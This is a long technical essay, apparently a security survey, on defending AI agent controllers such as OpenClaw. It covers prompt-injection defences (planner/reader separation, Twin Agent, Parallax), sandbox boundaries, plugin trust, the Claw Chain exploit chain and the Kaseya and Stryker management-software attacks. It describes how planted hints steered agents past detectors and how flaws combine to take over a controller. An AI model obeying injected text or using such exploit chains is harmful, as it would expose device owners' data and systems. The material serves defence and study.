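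Twin Agent needs a tougher test because it relies on the Safe Agent resisting the hint. Hu and colleagues used another model to write persuasive hints of up to 100 characters, then planted instructions telling the Explore Agent to copy them. In a test of that step alone, it copied them every time. Over full tasks, hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 (4.7%). When Hu and colleagues reran those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded, so the original successes seem to be partly due to chance. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, someone who could file 20 bug reports would have about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once.

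Twin Agent's averages also obscure a drop in completion on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, from 90.5% to 66.7%. Completion rose in the other three environments. On the software bugs, the design cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

Parallax instead tests whether its engine can stop harmful actions when an attacker completely controls the model. Three real models refused every attack in Fokou's preliminary runs, so he simulated this by sending the harmful actions directly to the engine. With the default settings, the engine stopped 277 of 280 harmful actions and blocked none of 50 legitimate ones. With the strictest settings, it stopped all 280 but also blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

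This is a sensible way to test a boundary. But Fokou wrote new rules after early tests, apparently on the same cases, exposed gaps, so unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often. He also did not measure how many whole tasks an agent could finish, and one or two wrongly blocked actions could ruin a long task. The classifier added about two seconds to each action it checked.

### Values that an attacker can choose

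CaMeL repairs a flaw in Willison's original design that lets an attack succeed without giving the planner any instructions. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The planner uses the reader to find the address. Someone who can edit the notes can make the reader return a different address, and the assistant then carries out the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

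The same thing could happen with a phone number. Suppose the developer adds, "and text the organiser my home address." The reader takes the number from the email. A format check confirms that it is a phone number but not that it belongs to the organiser. Kim and colleagues distinguish this kind of attack, which supplies false data instead of instructions, from prompt injection. Their examples include attacker-supplied values for financial transactions.

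The remedy is to check a message's recipient more strictly than its content. The developer's policy could accept numbers in the phone's contacts and ask the user about any other. Willison reports that CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent questions can tire users into approving everything. The contacts may also include the attacker's number, if the agent saved it from an earlier email.

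Calendar entries have a similar weakness. The title of Friday's meeting came from the email, and the phone stores it as ordinary calendar text. If the agent later reads the calendar and trusts the text, an instruction planted in the title reaches the planner. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a related attack in which planted text in a database passes from one agent to another. The runtime must either keep labels with stored data or treat everything it reads back from a device as untrusted. The second option is simpler and suits a phone, where much of the text comes from other people.

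Even an answer from a fixed list gives an attacker some control. Costa and colleagues suggest that a reader could choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. An attacker who steers the reader can choose forwarding. The list is safe only if every option would be acceptable even when an attacker chooses it, or if another check controls where the email goes. An attacker also gains more control with each additional answer, since ten yes-or-no answers can select among 1,024 courses of action.

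### Long tasks and hidden results

Hu and colleagues object that a planner that cannot see results is poorly suited to long tasks. A programmer fixing a bug, for example, cannot plan every step in advance, because deciding what to try next requires running the program and reading the error. In their software test, an agent with complete separation fixed none of the bugs.

That result makes Willison's design look worse than it is. The agent in the test could not read the bug report or receive any message from the reader, so it did not know what to fix. Willison's planner can at least pass hidden values to tools and read answers chosen from a fixed list.

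How much the objection matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data is. By their count, only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are not data-independent, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. The developer's email request belongs with the office tasks, while repairing a broken build looks more like the software bugs.

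FIDES lets the planner read short answers in a fixed form, although Costa and colleagues left that feature out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it. The narrow commands for the build server would already work this way, since `build.status` can return only "passed", "failed" or "running". But finding out why a build failed requires the compiler's messages, which may contain text from outside contributors.

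Twin Agent handles this kind of work much better, but there is a small chance that a hint will steer the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues also let the Safe Agent read the source code and the output of its own commands, so text planted there would reach it without passing through a hint. The design would suit a machine with a disposable copy of the code better than one with the signing key.

Another option is to accept a less general agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies a set of restrictive designs to ten kinds of agent, from simple assistants to programming tools. According to Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, these designs deliberately stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, and the researchers consider that a good trade for security. The trade is probably worthwhile for a calendar assistant, but someone who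 bought a general assistant may disagree.

For some requests, the conflict cannot be avoided. If the developer says, "Do whatever this email asks," the email's contents are supposed to determine the actions. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks similarly require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and Costa and colleagues count it as correct behaviour when FIDES blocks them. The developer can decide to trust a particular source, such as a to-do list that nobody else can edit, but dividing the work between models cannot replace that decision.

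### Attackers who do not need to steer the model

Separating the planner from the reader limits what a model steered by untrusted text can do, but it does not protect against an attacker who has taken over the controller's process or its host. That attacker can send commands to the devices without going through either model, change the labels, remove the policies and read every hidden value.

In the running example, text planted in the email could originally reach eight of the ten kinds of data. If the separation works and the runtime checks recipients and links, that text could no longer reach any of them. Someone with an administrator credential or control of the home server could still reach nine. A thief with the write scope could still reach eight, because the planner would treat the thief's messages as the developer's.

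Parallax separates the model from the code that runs commands, so an attacker who takes over only the model's process gains no direct access to the devices. But Fokou acknowledges that all protection fails if someone compromises the engine. In OpenClaw, the Gateway occupies the same position as the engine, and it also accepts connections from chat services, browsers and devices.

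## Confining the software on the controller and on each device

Confinement uses the operating system's rules to limit what a program can reach, even after an attacker controls it. An attacker who takes over the Gateway's process still has to obey those rules, because an ordinary program cannot switch them off.

An operator can confine the whole controller, just the tools that the agent runs on the controller's machine, or the node host on a paired computer. OpenClaw's own sandboxing covers only the tools. OpenClaw's *OpenShell* describes a setup in which shell commands run in a sandbox managed by OpenShell, a separate NVIDIA product, while the Gateway, the agent and its plugins stay on the host.

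### Five kinds of boundary

The table lists the boundaries roughly in order, from the weakest, which takes the fewest resources, to the strongest, which takes the most. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to files, memory and hardware.

| Boundary | What it blocks | What stays shared | What often undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operating-system account | Access to other accounts' private files | Kernel, network, installed programs | Files open to every account, administrator rights without a password |
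| Container | Access to the host's other files and processes | Kernel | Mounted folders, access to the container software's controls |
| System-call and network filter | Forbidden requests to the kernel, connections to unlisted addresses | Kernel, everything on the permitted list | Broad lists, permitted sites that accept uploads |
| Virtual machine | Direct access to the host's kernel and files | Hardware, virtualisation software | Shared folders, host services opened to the machine |
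| Separate physical machine | Direct access to the other machine's system and hardware | Network, any accounts both machines use | Stored logins, pairing that allows shell commands |

A separate account takes almost no effort to set up. If the node host on the developer's laptop runs under its own account, the kernel blocks it from opening the browsing history in the developer's home folder, whatever command the Gateway sends. The inconvenience is that the developer and the agent now need a shared folder for files they both edit.

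A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network. But a folder that the operator mounts in the container is still the real folder on the host, so a program inside can change the host's files. Mounting Docker's control socket, which programs use to send commands to the Docker container software, is particularly dangerous because a program with access to it can start another container with the host's whole disk attached.

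System-call filters restrict the requests a program makes to the kernel, and operators usually add them to one of the other boundaries. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a related design for Claude Code, a coding agent. The user lists the files and network domains that shell commands may access, and the operating system enforces those limits on every command and any program it starts. This avoids the main weakness of OpenClaw's allowlist, which relies on predicting what a command will do from its text. The same limits apply to `python3 setup.py` whatever code the file contains. But stolen data can still be sent to a permitted domain. An agent allowed to download libraries from a code-hosting site may also be able to upload the developer's source code there.

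A filter also has to cover every route a program can take. Pirch and colleagues describe IronClaw, a security-focused agent that runs tools in WebAssembly, a restricted format for programs, and limits them to one folder and a list of web addresses. IronClaw sandboxes only the tools it calls directly, not those it reaches through a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

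A virtual machine uses more memory than a container and takes more work to maintain, but it has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel still has to get through the virtualisation software. Docker sells sandboxes that run agents in small virtual machines, though changes made inside them can still affect the host and other sandboxes. According to Docker's documentation, changes to a directly mounted working folder appear on the host in real time. Sandboxes can also share a store of skills, and one with write permission can change the skills that others use, so an attacker could plant instructions for another agent without escaping the virtual machine.

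Exceptions made for convenience create other openings. Docker's guide to running OpenClaw in one of these sandboxes has the agent use a language model running on the host. The model accepts only local connections, so the guide adds a script of about 20 lines to forward the requests and an exception that lets the sandbox reach the host's local address. The exception doesn't specify a port, so it may also expose other services on the host that trust local connections.

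Moving a controller to a separate physical machine removes the shared kernel and hardware, but the controller can still send commands to the devices paired with it. If the developer moves the Gateway to a spare computer but keeps the laptop paired and allows shell commands on it, an attacker who takes over the spare computer can still use those commands to read the laptop's files.

### Confining the controller or the devices

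Whether confinement protects the paired devices depends on which program the operator confines. In the running example, the developer could put the Gateway in a virtual machine on the home server or run each node host under its own account. Suppose the laptop's account can read documents and saved email but not browsing history, and the build server's account can read the source code but not the signing key. The totals below count the ten kinds of data on the devices and assume that the account restrictions are not bypassed.

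| Change | Model steered by injected text | Attacker in control of the Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 |
| Gateway in a virtual machine | 8 | 9 |
| Node hosts under restricted accounts | 6 | 7 |

The virtual machine protects anything else on the home server, such as backups, but it changes neither total because the Gateway still needs its connections to the devices. The restricted accounts reduce both totals because the paired computers enforce the restrictions, and the Gateway cannot change them without an administrator login. If the developer also replaced the build server's shell command with the narrow commands described earlier, the totals would fall to five and six.

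NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a wrapper that confines the controller by running OpenClaw inside OpenShell instead of rewriting it. As of June 2026, NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* lists what NemoClaw adds to the stock sandbox. NemoClaw makes the agent's home folder read-only, locks the folder that holds OpenClaw's settings, and lets the agent write only to a few designated places. It also removes compilers and a network-probing tool, and keeps the host's sensitive environment variables out of the sandbox.

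Locking the settings should stop a steered model from saving a weaker policy. An attacker who controls the running Gateway would not need to save one, because they could change the program's behavior in memory. Pirch and colleagues found that NemoClaw also fails to stop someone from registering arbitrary tools or redirecting a trusted tool's name to a different program.

Researchers disagree about how much NemoClaw isolates. Pirch and colleagues write that it puts the whole agent in a sandbox and is the only one of the four agents they examined with full network filtering. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, credit it only with running the Gateway and the tools as separate users. They tested a version from March, so the two descriptions may reflect different releases or setups. An operator should check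 how an installation is laid out before relying on either description.

### Add-ons inside the Gateway's process

Operating systems protect processes from each other, but they do not normally protect parts of the same process from each other. OpenClaw loads native plugins into the Gateway's process. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) confirms that OpenClaw treats these plugins as trusted code.

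A hostile plugin therefore starts with all the access the Gateway has. It can read credentials from memory and use the open connections to the devices. It can do this without influencing the model, so dividing the agent into a planner and a reader does not stop it. A sandbox for tools does not stop it either, because plugin code stays on the Gateway's host even when the agent's shell commands run elsewhere. If the operator confines the whole Gateway, the plugin is confined too, but it can still use the Gateway's authority to command the devices.

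Niu and colleagues found that malicious plugins bundled with skills succeeded in every test on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model the agent used. They all failed on SeClaw, a streamlined version of OpenClaw with added defences, because it does not load any plugins bundled with skills and so did not have to detect which ones were malicious.

SeClaw also runs in a Docker sandbox, audits skills and the agent's memory, keeps separate context for each chat channel, and can restore earlier snapshots. It has fewer configuration settings, so an attacker has fewer ways to weaken it. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that some of this protection comes from giving up features. An owner who depends on a bundled plugin would have to do without it or accept the risk again.

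A controller could still support plugins by running each one as a separate process, much as OpenSSH splits its server. A weather plugin, for example, could contact one weather service and return text, with no access to device connections. The controller would also have to ask the operator again when an update requested more access. In OpenClaw, this separation would require a narrow interface between the Gateway and its plugins, and developers would have to rewrite plugins that rely on direct access to the Gateway. Until then, installing a native plugin effectively gives its author control of the Gateway.

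### Using a service without holding its key

A sandbox cannot keep a key secret from the code running inside it if the key is in there too. Agents often need keys, for example to call a model provider or download private source code. The easiest way to supply one is through an environment variable, which the programs in the sandbox can usually read. A credential broker keeps the key outside and makes the authenticated request on the sandbox's behalf:

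1. The program in the sandbox sends its request without the real key.
2. The broker checks that the program may contact that service and, ideally, that it may perform that operation.
3. The broker adds the key and sends the request.
4. The broker returns the response without the key.

OpenSSH's monitor works on the same principle when it returns a signature but keeps the server's private key. OpenClaw recommends storing API keys as "providers", OpenShell's term for stored credentials, instead of in the sandbox's environment variables. Pirch and colleagues report that NemoClaw likewise keeps credentials where the agent cannot directly read them.

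OpenClaw's default settings let OpenShell create missing providers from credentials already available to the Gateway's process. This saves work, but it may give a sandbox access to a service the operator didn't intend it to use. An operator can turn off `autoProviders` and create only the providers the agent needs.

A broker prevents theft of the key, but a steered agent can still misuse the service. For example, it can ask the broker to delete a repository if the broker permits deletions, which makes the broker another potential confused deputy. The broker's rules should therefore cover operations as well as destinations. A broker that only lets the agent download one repository gives much better protection than one that adds the key to any request for the same site.

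Even a permissive broker makes recovery easier. Once the operator shuts down the compromised sandbox, the attacker can no longer make requests through it, whereas a copied key works until someone replaces it. The broker doesn't help if the attacker takes over the machine where it keeps its keys, which in a small installation may be the controller's own host.

### Claw Chain

A useful sandbox needs a way to exchange files with the outside, and the code that provides it can have its own flaws. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) describes four flaws that the security firm reported to OpenClaw in April 2026. Two were in the file bridge, which gives the agent access to files in the OpenShell sandbox and on the host. OpenClaw fixed all four in version 2026.4.22.

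In OpenShell's default "mirror" mode, OpenClaw copies the working folder into the sandbox before each shell command and copies the changes back afterwards. The agent's file tools go through a bridge that can reach files on the host that the sandbox cannot, so the bridge has to make sure every requested file is inside the working folder.

Before the fix, the bridge checked a file's path and then used that path to open the file. Part of a path can be a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another location. If someone changes a link between the check and the use, the bridge reads or writes a different file that it never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It resembles the earlier case of a script that changes after the developer approves it, except that here the gap may last only a fraction of a second.

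It is more reliable to open the file first, check which file is actually open, and then read through the same file handle. According to OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026), OpenClaw's fix for reads does this and refuses to follow links where the operating system supports that. For writes, OpenClaw now checks the real destination, rejects unsafe links, and uses functions restricted to the permitted folder, according to OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026).

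The other two flaws were outside the bridge, one of them in the allowlist for shell commands. A heredoc is a block of text inside a shell command. If its opening marker is unquoted, the shell replaces variable names in the block with their values. OpenClaw's check missed this, so a command that looked harmless could print API keys from environment variables. GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026) shows that the repair also had to block line continuations inside heredocs. OpenClaw had fixed a variant of this trick for double-quoted text in February.

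The remaining flaw was in the Gateway's MCP loopback, a connection for programs on its own machine. A program with a valid token could claim in a request header that it was acting for the owner, and OpenClaw accepted the claim. According to Corgea's copy of the advisory, OpenClaw now issues separate tokens for owners and others, and identifies the caller by the token alone.

Cyera combines the flaws into one attack. An attacker first runs code inside the sandbox, perhaps by injecting text that steers the agent. The attacker then uses the read and heredoc flaws to collect credentials, the loopback flaw to gain the owner's powers, and the write flaw to leave a backdoor or change the configuration. With the owner's powers over the Gateway's settings, the attacker could also change the policy on device commands.

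The loopback step requires a valid token and a network route to the Gateway's local connection. The stolen files might supply the token, but if the OpenShell sandbox runs on separate infrastructure, strict network rules might block the route and break the chain. Cyera also lists malicious plugins as a way into the sandbox, but a native plugin already runs inside the Gateway and would not need the chain.

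Cyera and the public records rate some of the flaws very differently:

| Flaw | What it allowed | Cyera's score | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | Writing outside the permitted folder | 9.6 | 5.3 or 6.0, depending on the edition of the scale |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Reading outside the permitted folder | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-44115 | Printing secrets through an approved command | 8.8 | Moderate, without a score |
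| CVE-2026-44118 | Claiming the owner's powers | 7.8 | 8.5 in OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) |

Cyera's assessment differs most from the public scores on the write flaw. The scores rate the attack as difficult and cover only damage to files, while Cyera describes lasting control of the host. Cyera's view of the consequences is more useful to someone running a controller, because one altered settings file can change what every device will accept. The attack is probably hard to time, as the public scores indicate, though an automated agent can make many attempts.

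Cyera also reports that between about 65,000 and 180,000 OpenClaw servers were open to the internet, depending on the search service used to count them. Those figures do not measure how many installations were vulnerable to Claw Chain. Some of the servers may have had the fix or never used OpenShell, and an installation that was not open to the internet could still receive a malicious email.

The file bridge had failed in similar ways before. GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026) describes a flaw disclosed in March, in which OpenClaw checked a file's final destination but did not secure the folder where it first created a temporary copy. Averlon's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg* describes another gap between check and use, in reading files from a remote sandbox, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.3.31. OpenClaw fixed Cyera's two file flaws about three weeks later. As with the credential flaws, developers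 had to get the same kind of check right in several places. The loopback also needed another repair because, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026), callers other than the owner could skip the rules on owner-only tools.

OpenClaw's current bridge checks the resolved path before every file operation in mirror mode and rejects links in the middle of a path. It also leaves out Git's data folders and certain folders of hooks (scripts that run automatically), so that repository credentials do not enter the sandbox and trusted hook code stays on the host. The bridge still copies ordinary files back to the host, so if a compromised agent changes a build script and the developer later runs it there, the attacker's code runs outside the sandbox even if the bridge has no flaw.

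OpenShell's "remote" mode avoids this by copying the files into the sandbox once and never copying changes back automatically. The developer has to fetch finished work, and edits made on the host do not appear in the sandbox until the operator recreates it. This inconvenience is reasonable when the agent reads code from strangers.

### Windows, Android and iOS

Operating systems can provide some of this separation. In late 2025, Microsoft began testing this for agents in preview builds of Windows 11. Each agent gets its own account and works in an "agent workspace", a separate desktop session that runs alongside the user's. The feature was off by default in the preview, and only an administrator could turn it on.

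The separate account lets Windows apply different file permissions to the agent and its owner. The separate desktop should also make it harder for an agent to click "allow" on a prompt meant for the owner. But an agent that can work with the owner's Documents and Downloads folders can still leak their contents. The workspace is lighter than a full virtual machine and shares the same Windows kernel. It does not automatically confine a program such as OpenClaw's node host, which an owner can still run under an ordinary account.

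Android and iOS are stricter by default, and their basic protections have shipped for years. Each app runs in its own sandbox and normally cannot open another app's private files. Pirch and colleagues note that apps on both systems declare the permissions they need, and users grant access to protected data and features. If an attacker takes over the Gateway, these permissions still limit what commands can do on the phone.

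Android 16, released in 2025, added app functions, which let an app offer specific actions to an agent. For example, a notes app could offer a function that creates a note without letting the agent read the rest of the app's data. Android 16 reserves the permission to call other apps' functions for privileged system software, so an ordinary app such as OpenClaw's cannot get it by asking the user.

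An ordinary Android app can instead control the screen through the accessibility service, a released feature built for people who have difficulty using a phone. The user has to switch it on, but it then bypasses the separation between apps, so an agent can access text messages without permission to read them. App functions are much easier to limit because each describes a particular action.

iOS does not give ordinary apps an equivalent way to operate other apps. Developers can offer actions to Siri and Apple's Shortcuts app through App Intents, which is also a released feature, but this does not let a third-party agent call any app it likes. iOS also suspends most apps soon after they leave the screen and does not let a background app take photos. A compromised controller therefore cannot quietly use the camera through OpenClaw's app while the phone is in the owner's pocket. The same rule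 makes the phone less useful as a paired device, because some legitimate commands fail until the owner opens the app.

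## Dividing a fleet so that one compromise cannot reach every device

Phone permissions and restricted accounts limit what a hostile controller can do to each device, but the controller is still connected to all of them. An operator can divide the devices among several controllers, so that someone who takes over one controller has no connection to the devices on the others.

### Which devices belong together

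OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per Gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Its reason is that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority to use them. If two flatmates pair their phones with one controller, either of them can ask the agent for the other's photos. People who wouldn't lend each other an unlocked phone need separate controllers for their devices.

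Device sensitivity matters when dividing a fleet, even if one person owns every device. The build server in the running example holds the signing key, so it belongs on a controller that reads as little outside text as possible.

The operator should also consider which devices work together. The developer wants the agent to copy meetings from email on the laptop to the phone's calendar, which is much easier if both devices share a controller. Ordinary tasks rarely involve both the phone and the build server, so giving those two separate controllers causes little inconvenience.

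Some devices are hard to assign to a controller. An accountant's laptop, for example, may hold payroll data and also receive invoices from strangers. Moving the laptop to another controller doesn't separate the payroll data from the invoices, so the operator has to rely on narrow commands or separate accounts on the laptop itself.

### Several agents on one controller

Running a home agent and a work agent on one Gateway may not provide the same separation, because by default an agent that runs outside a sandbox can read and search every other agent's sessions (conversations) and send messages to them. A stranger who steers the home agent could look up what the work agent has discussed or send it a request to carry out with its own tools. The software marks such messages as coming from another session and not from the user, according to OpenClaw's *Session tools* as of June 2026, but this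 helps only if the receiving model acts on the distinction.

This default used to be narrower. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) recorded in February that session tools reached further than some operators intended. Version 2026.2.15 limited each session by default to itself and the sessions it had started, and the June documentation still gave that default. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for version 2026.9.2 warn that agents can now access each other's conversations, including those of other users, if the operator leaves the settings out. An operator who relied on the old default could expose those conversations by updating.

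OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes two ways to restrict access again. Setting `tools.sessions.visibility` to `agent` limits each agent to its own sessions, although these can include several people's conversations. Setting it to `self` limits each agent to its current session. The operator can also list the agents allowed to contact each other. But deleting an agent removes its name from the list, and OpenClaw treats an empty list as no list. Deleting the last agent on the list therefore lets all the remaining agents reach each other, unless the visibility setting prevents it.

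A sandbox limits which conversations the agent inside it can read, but agents outside it can still read that agent's conversations.

Claude Code shares less by default. According to Anthropic, its sessions can send each other messages but not their conversation history or files. A message can still carry planted instructions from one session to another.

Even with the strictest settings, agents on one Gateway share its process, stored credentials and device connections. Restricting sessions makes it harder for a compromise to spread from a steered model, but it does not stop someone who takes over the Gateway.

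### Running more than one controller

OpenClaw has an experimental tool, `openclaw fleet`, that runs several complete Gateways on one machine. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* calls each one a cell. Each cell has its own container, network, credentials, stored data and chat accounts, and cells cannot connect directly to each other's containers. By default, they can still connect to any internet address, so an attacker inside a cell can upload whatever it holds. The operator can block these connections with an internal network if the containers run in Podman, or with firewall rules on the host if they run in Docker.

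The tool protects cells from each other but not from the host. An administrator of the host can read every cell's data and tokens, and OpenClaw explicitly states that the design does not try to withstand a compromised host. It recommends separate virtual or physical machines, each with its own administrator, for people who don't trust the same host administrator.

Trilogy AI's *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup* describes a simpler arrangement on a Mac. Each group of agents has a separate Gateway with its own API keys, token and data folder, which limits the damage from a leaked token. But if all the Gateways run under one Mac account, a program started through one can probably read the others' files, so each Gateway should have its own account.

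Every extra controller needs its own updates, keys and settings, and no single agent can carry out a task that spans two of them. Some of these tasks can be handled without connecting the controllers. For example, if a developer only wants to know when a build finishes, the build server can send "passed" or "failed" through an ordinary notification service.

### The example with two controllers

Suppose the developer leaves the phone and laptop on the home server and pairs the build server with a second controller on a small separate computer. The second controller has its own token, model-provider key and chat account, and the developer operates it only from its own keyboard. Everything else stays as in the first count, including shell commands without prompts. The table shows how many of the ten kinds of data on the devices an attacker could fetch:

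| Starting point | One controller | Home controller after the split | Build controller after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model steered by injected text | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Stolen credential with write scope | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Stolen administrator credential | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Full control of the controller's host | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Control of the phone | 10 | 8 | Not paired |

An attacker who steals a credential with only the read scope still reaches no devices, while one who controls the laptop still reaches three, and one who controls the build server still reaches two.

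The split does not protect the signing key from text that the build controller's own agent reads, such as a compiler message quoting an outside contributor's code. If the developer also replaced the build server's shell command with the three narrow commands described earlier, every figure in the last column would fall to zero, as long as the builds could not leak the code or the key.

Small conveniences can undo the split. If both controllers ran as cells on the home server, an attacker who took over that server would again reach nine devices. If the developer enrolled the phone as an operator of both controllers, an attacker who controlled the phone would reach all ten.

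### Keeping devices from reaching each other

Separate controllers give little protection if an attacker can move between the devices by another route. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST also known as SP 800-207, explains that when a network relies on perimeter defences, attackers who get past them can move around inside unhindered. Under zero trust, a machine gets no access merely because of its network location or owner, and each request must be separately authenticated and authorised.

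NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists factors that an access decision can consider, including the requester's identity and role, the health of the requesting device, the sensitivity of the data and whether the behaviour is usual. This is a reason for a controller not to approve a device just because its address is on the home network.

Four network rules follow from the same reasoning. Each one limits a lateral movement technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue:

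| Rule | Technique it limits | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Devices connect outward to their controller and accept no incoming connections | Remote Services: logging in to another machine through a service such as SSH | The build server does not accept SSH logins from the home network |
| Devices cannot connect to one another | Exploitation of Remote Services: attacking a flaw in another machine's network software | The router blocks traffic between the laptop and the build server |
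| No credential works in both groups | Use Alternate Authentication Material: presenting a stolen token instead of a password | The laptop holds no token for the build controller |
| The groups share no service that both can write to | Taint Shared Content: planting a file where another machine will use it | The two controllers have separate skill folders |

OpenClaw fits the outward-only rule because its devices open the connection to the Gateway. The exception is its SSH check for new devices, which requires the Gateway to log in to them. Operators can turn that check off with `sshVerify: false` and compare the device's key by hand.

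The rule about shared services is the hardest to follow. If the developer writes code on the laptop and the build server compiles it, both groups depend on the same code repository. An attacker who controls the laptop could add malicious code to the next release, or a build script that uploads the signing key, without connecting to the build controller. The developer could set the build server to accept only changes that someone has approved using a machine outside the home group. A shared service can also connect agents that the operator meant to isolate, because one agent can leave text there for another to read.

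ATT&CK also lists a technique called Software Deployment Tools, in which an attacker uses a company's own management software to run commands on its machines. An agent controller is this kind of software. None of the four rules stops the attack, because the commands arrive over the connection that each device opened. Zero-trust identity checks don't stop it either, because a hijacked controller has the right credentials. Two attacks on conventional management software show what can happen.

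### Kaseya and Stryker

Kaseya VSA is software that IT service companies use to manage their customers' computers. In July 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in the version that those companies ran on their own servers, and used it to attack the companies and their customers with ransomware, according to *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Field Effect's *Kaseya supply chain attacks result in multiple ransomware events* (2021) explains that the software had administrator rights on the customers' machines by design, and early reports indicated that the ransomware arrived as what looked like an automatic update.

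Paubox reports that the attack spread from fewer than 60 direct customers to around 1,500 other businesses. Kaseya estimated "fewer than 1,500 downstream businesses", according to Cybersecurity Help's *CISA, FBI publish guidance for MSPs and their customers*. On these figures, each compromised service company exposed roughly 25 others on average.

The attack on Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment, began on 11 March 2026. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm that the attack disrupted its Microsoft systems globally, which interrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. The updates, which run to 19 March, don't mention wiped devices. But employees told The Record that the attack had erased all their devices managed by Microsoft Intune, a service for administering a company's computers and phones. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that the attackers had abused Intune to wipe thousands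 of devices.

An alert from CISA (2026), to which Microsoft and Stryker contributed, cites the attack as a reason to defend against misuse of legitimate management software and recommends extra approval for device wiping. Together, these sources are good evidence that devices were wiped through Intune, but not of how many. The attackers claimed more than 200,000 devices, but Stryker had not confirmed that figure, according to VPNCentral's *Stryker confirms destructive cyberattack as Handala-linked incident disrupts global operations*.

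The attack also offers some evidence for dividing systems. Stryker told customers that the attack had not reached SurgiCount, its product for counting surgical sponges, which ran in a separate cloud with no standard network path to the affected systems. Another unaffected product, Vocera Ease, ran on Amazon's cloud but used Microsoft's Entra ID for signing in. Stryker said the attack did not reach the sign-in component. If it had, Vocera Ease might have been exposed through its logins even though it ran on Amazon's servers. These are Stryker's assurances to its customers, made in the first days of an investigation.

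### Limits on commands to many devices

CISA's alert recommends giving administrators only the permissions their daily work requires, including limits on which devices they can act on. It also recommends phishing-resistant sign-in and requiring a second administrative account to approve wiping devices, changing scripts and applications, or changing administrators' roles. Without approval for role changes, an attacker with one account could create the second approver.

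A controller can apply the same rule to any command that wipes, unlocks or installs software on a device. It can also limit how many devices receive such a command each hour, and delay the command so that someone has time to cancel it. If the attacker starts at once, the number of devices affected before someone intervenes is at most

devices affected = r × (t − d)

where r is the number of devices allowed per hour, t is the number of hours until someone stops the attack, and d is the delay in hours. If t is shorter than d, the number is zero. Suppose a company has 300 laptops, a limit of ten per hour and a one-hour delay. If someone notices after three hours and cancels the waiting commands, the attacker has wiped at most 20 laptops. Without limits, the attacker could have wiped all 300 in the first few minutes.

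How well each control works depends on where it runs and what the attacker holds:

| Control | Attacker has one administrator account | Attacker controls the management server |
|---|---|---|
| Second approval checked by the server | Holds | Fails |
| Hourly limit counted by the server | Holds if the account cannot change it | Fails |
| Delay enforced by each device | Holds if the server cannot change it | Holds if the server cannot change it |
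| Second approver's signature checked by each device | Holds | Holds if the approver's key is elsewhere |

The Kaseya attackers exploited the server's software, so a second approval on that server would probably not have stopped them. The American Hospital Association (AHA) says US agencies also advised service companies to accept remote-management traffic only between known pairs of addresses. That could have kept an outside attacker from reaching the server. A second approval looks more useful against an attack like the one on Stryker, if the attackers controlled only one administrator account.

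An hourly limit is harder to move onto the devices, because each laptop receives only its own commands and cannot count those sent to the others. A separate approval service could enforce the limit by issuing at most ten signed permits an hour, each valid for one command on one device. The service would keep its signing key away from the controller, and each device would wipe itself only if it received a valid permit.

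If a computer accepts shell commands, an attacker can use them to delete files or install programs without a dedicated delete or install command. The limits therefore have to cover the shell command too, which would make an agent tedious to use on computers where it runs hundreds of commands. Replacing the shell with narrow commands avoids this problem.

OpenClaw documents Gateway rate limits, including lockouts, throttles and cooldowns. An operator should check whether any of them counts commands across devices, since a limit on failed logins does not stop someone who already has a valid session.

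Strict limits also need exceptions. Someone who loses a phone wants to wipe it immediately, so a company might let one administrator wipe one device a day without delay. An urgent security update has to reach every device quickly. Two administrators could approve it for a few machines first, then for the rest once it works on those. Someone who runs a controller alone has no second approver but can keep the approval key on a separate device. This helps against a stolen credential, but not against their own mistakes.

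### After a suspected compromise

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells owners to stop the Gateway, close its network exposure, replace credentials, review logs and settings, and then collect evidence. That order suits a stolen token. It is less safe if the attacker may control the host, because stopping the Gateway does not stop other programs there. The page also omits the removal of paired devices, which an attacker may have added. A more cautious order would be:

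1. Stop the Gateway and disconnect its machine from the network.
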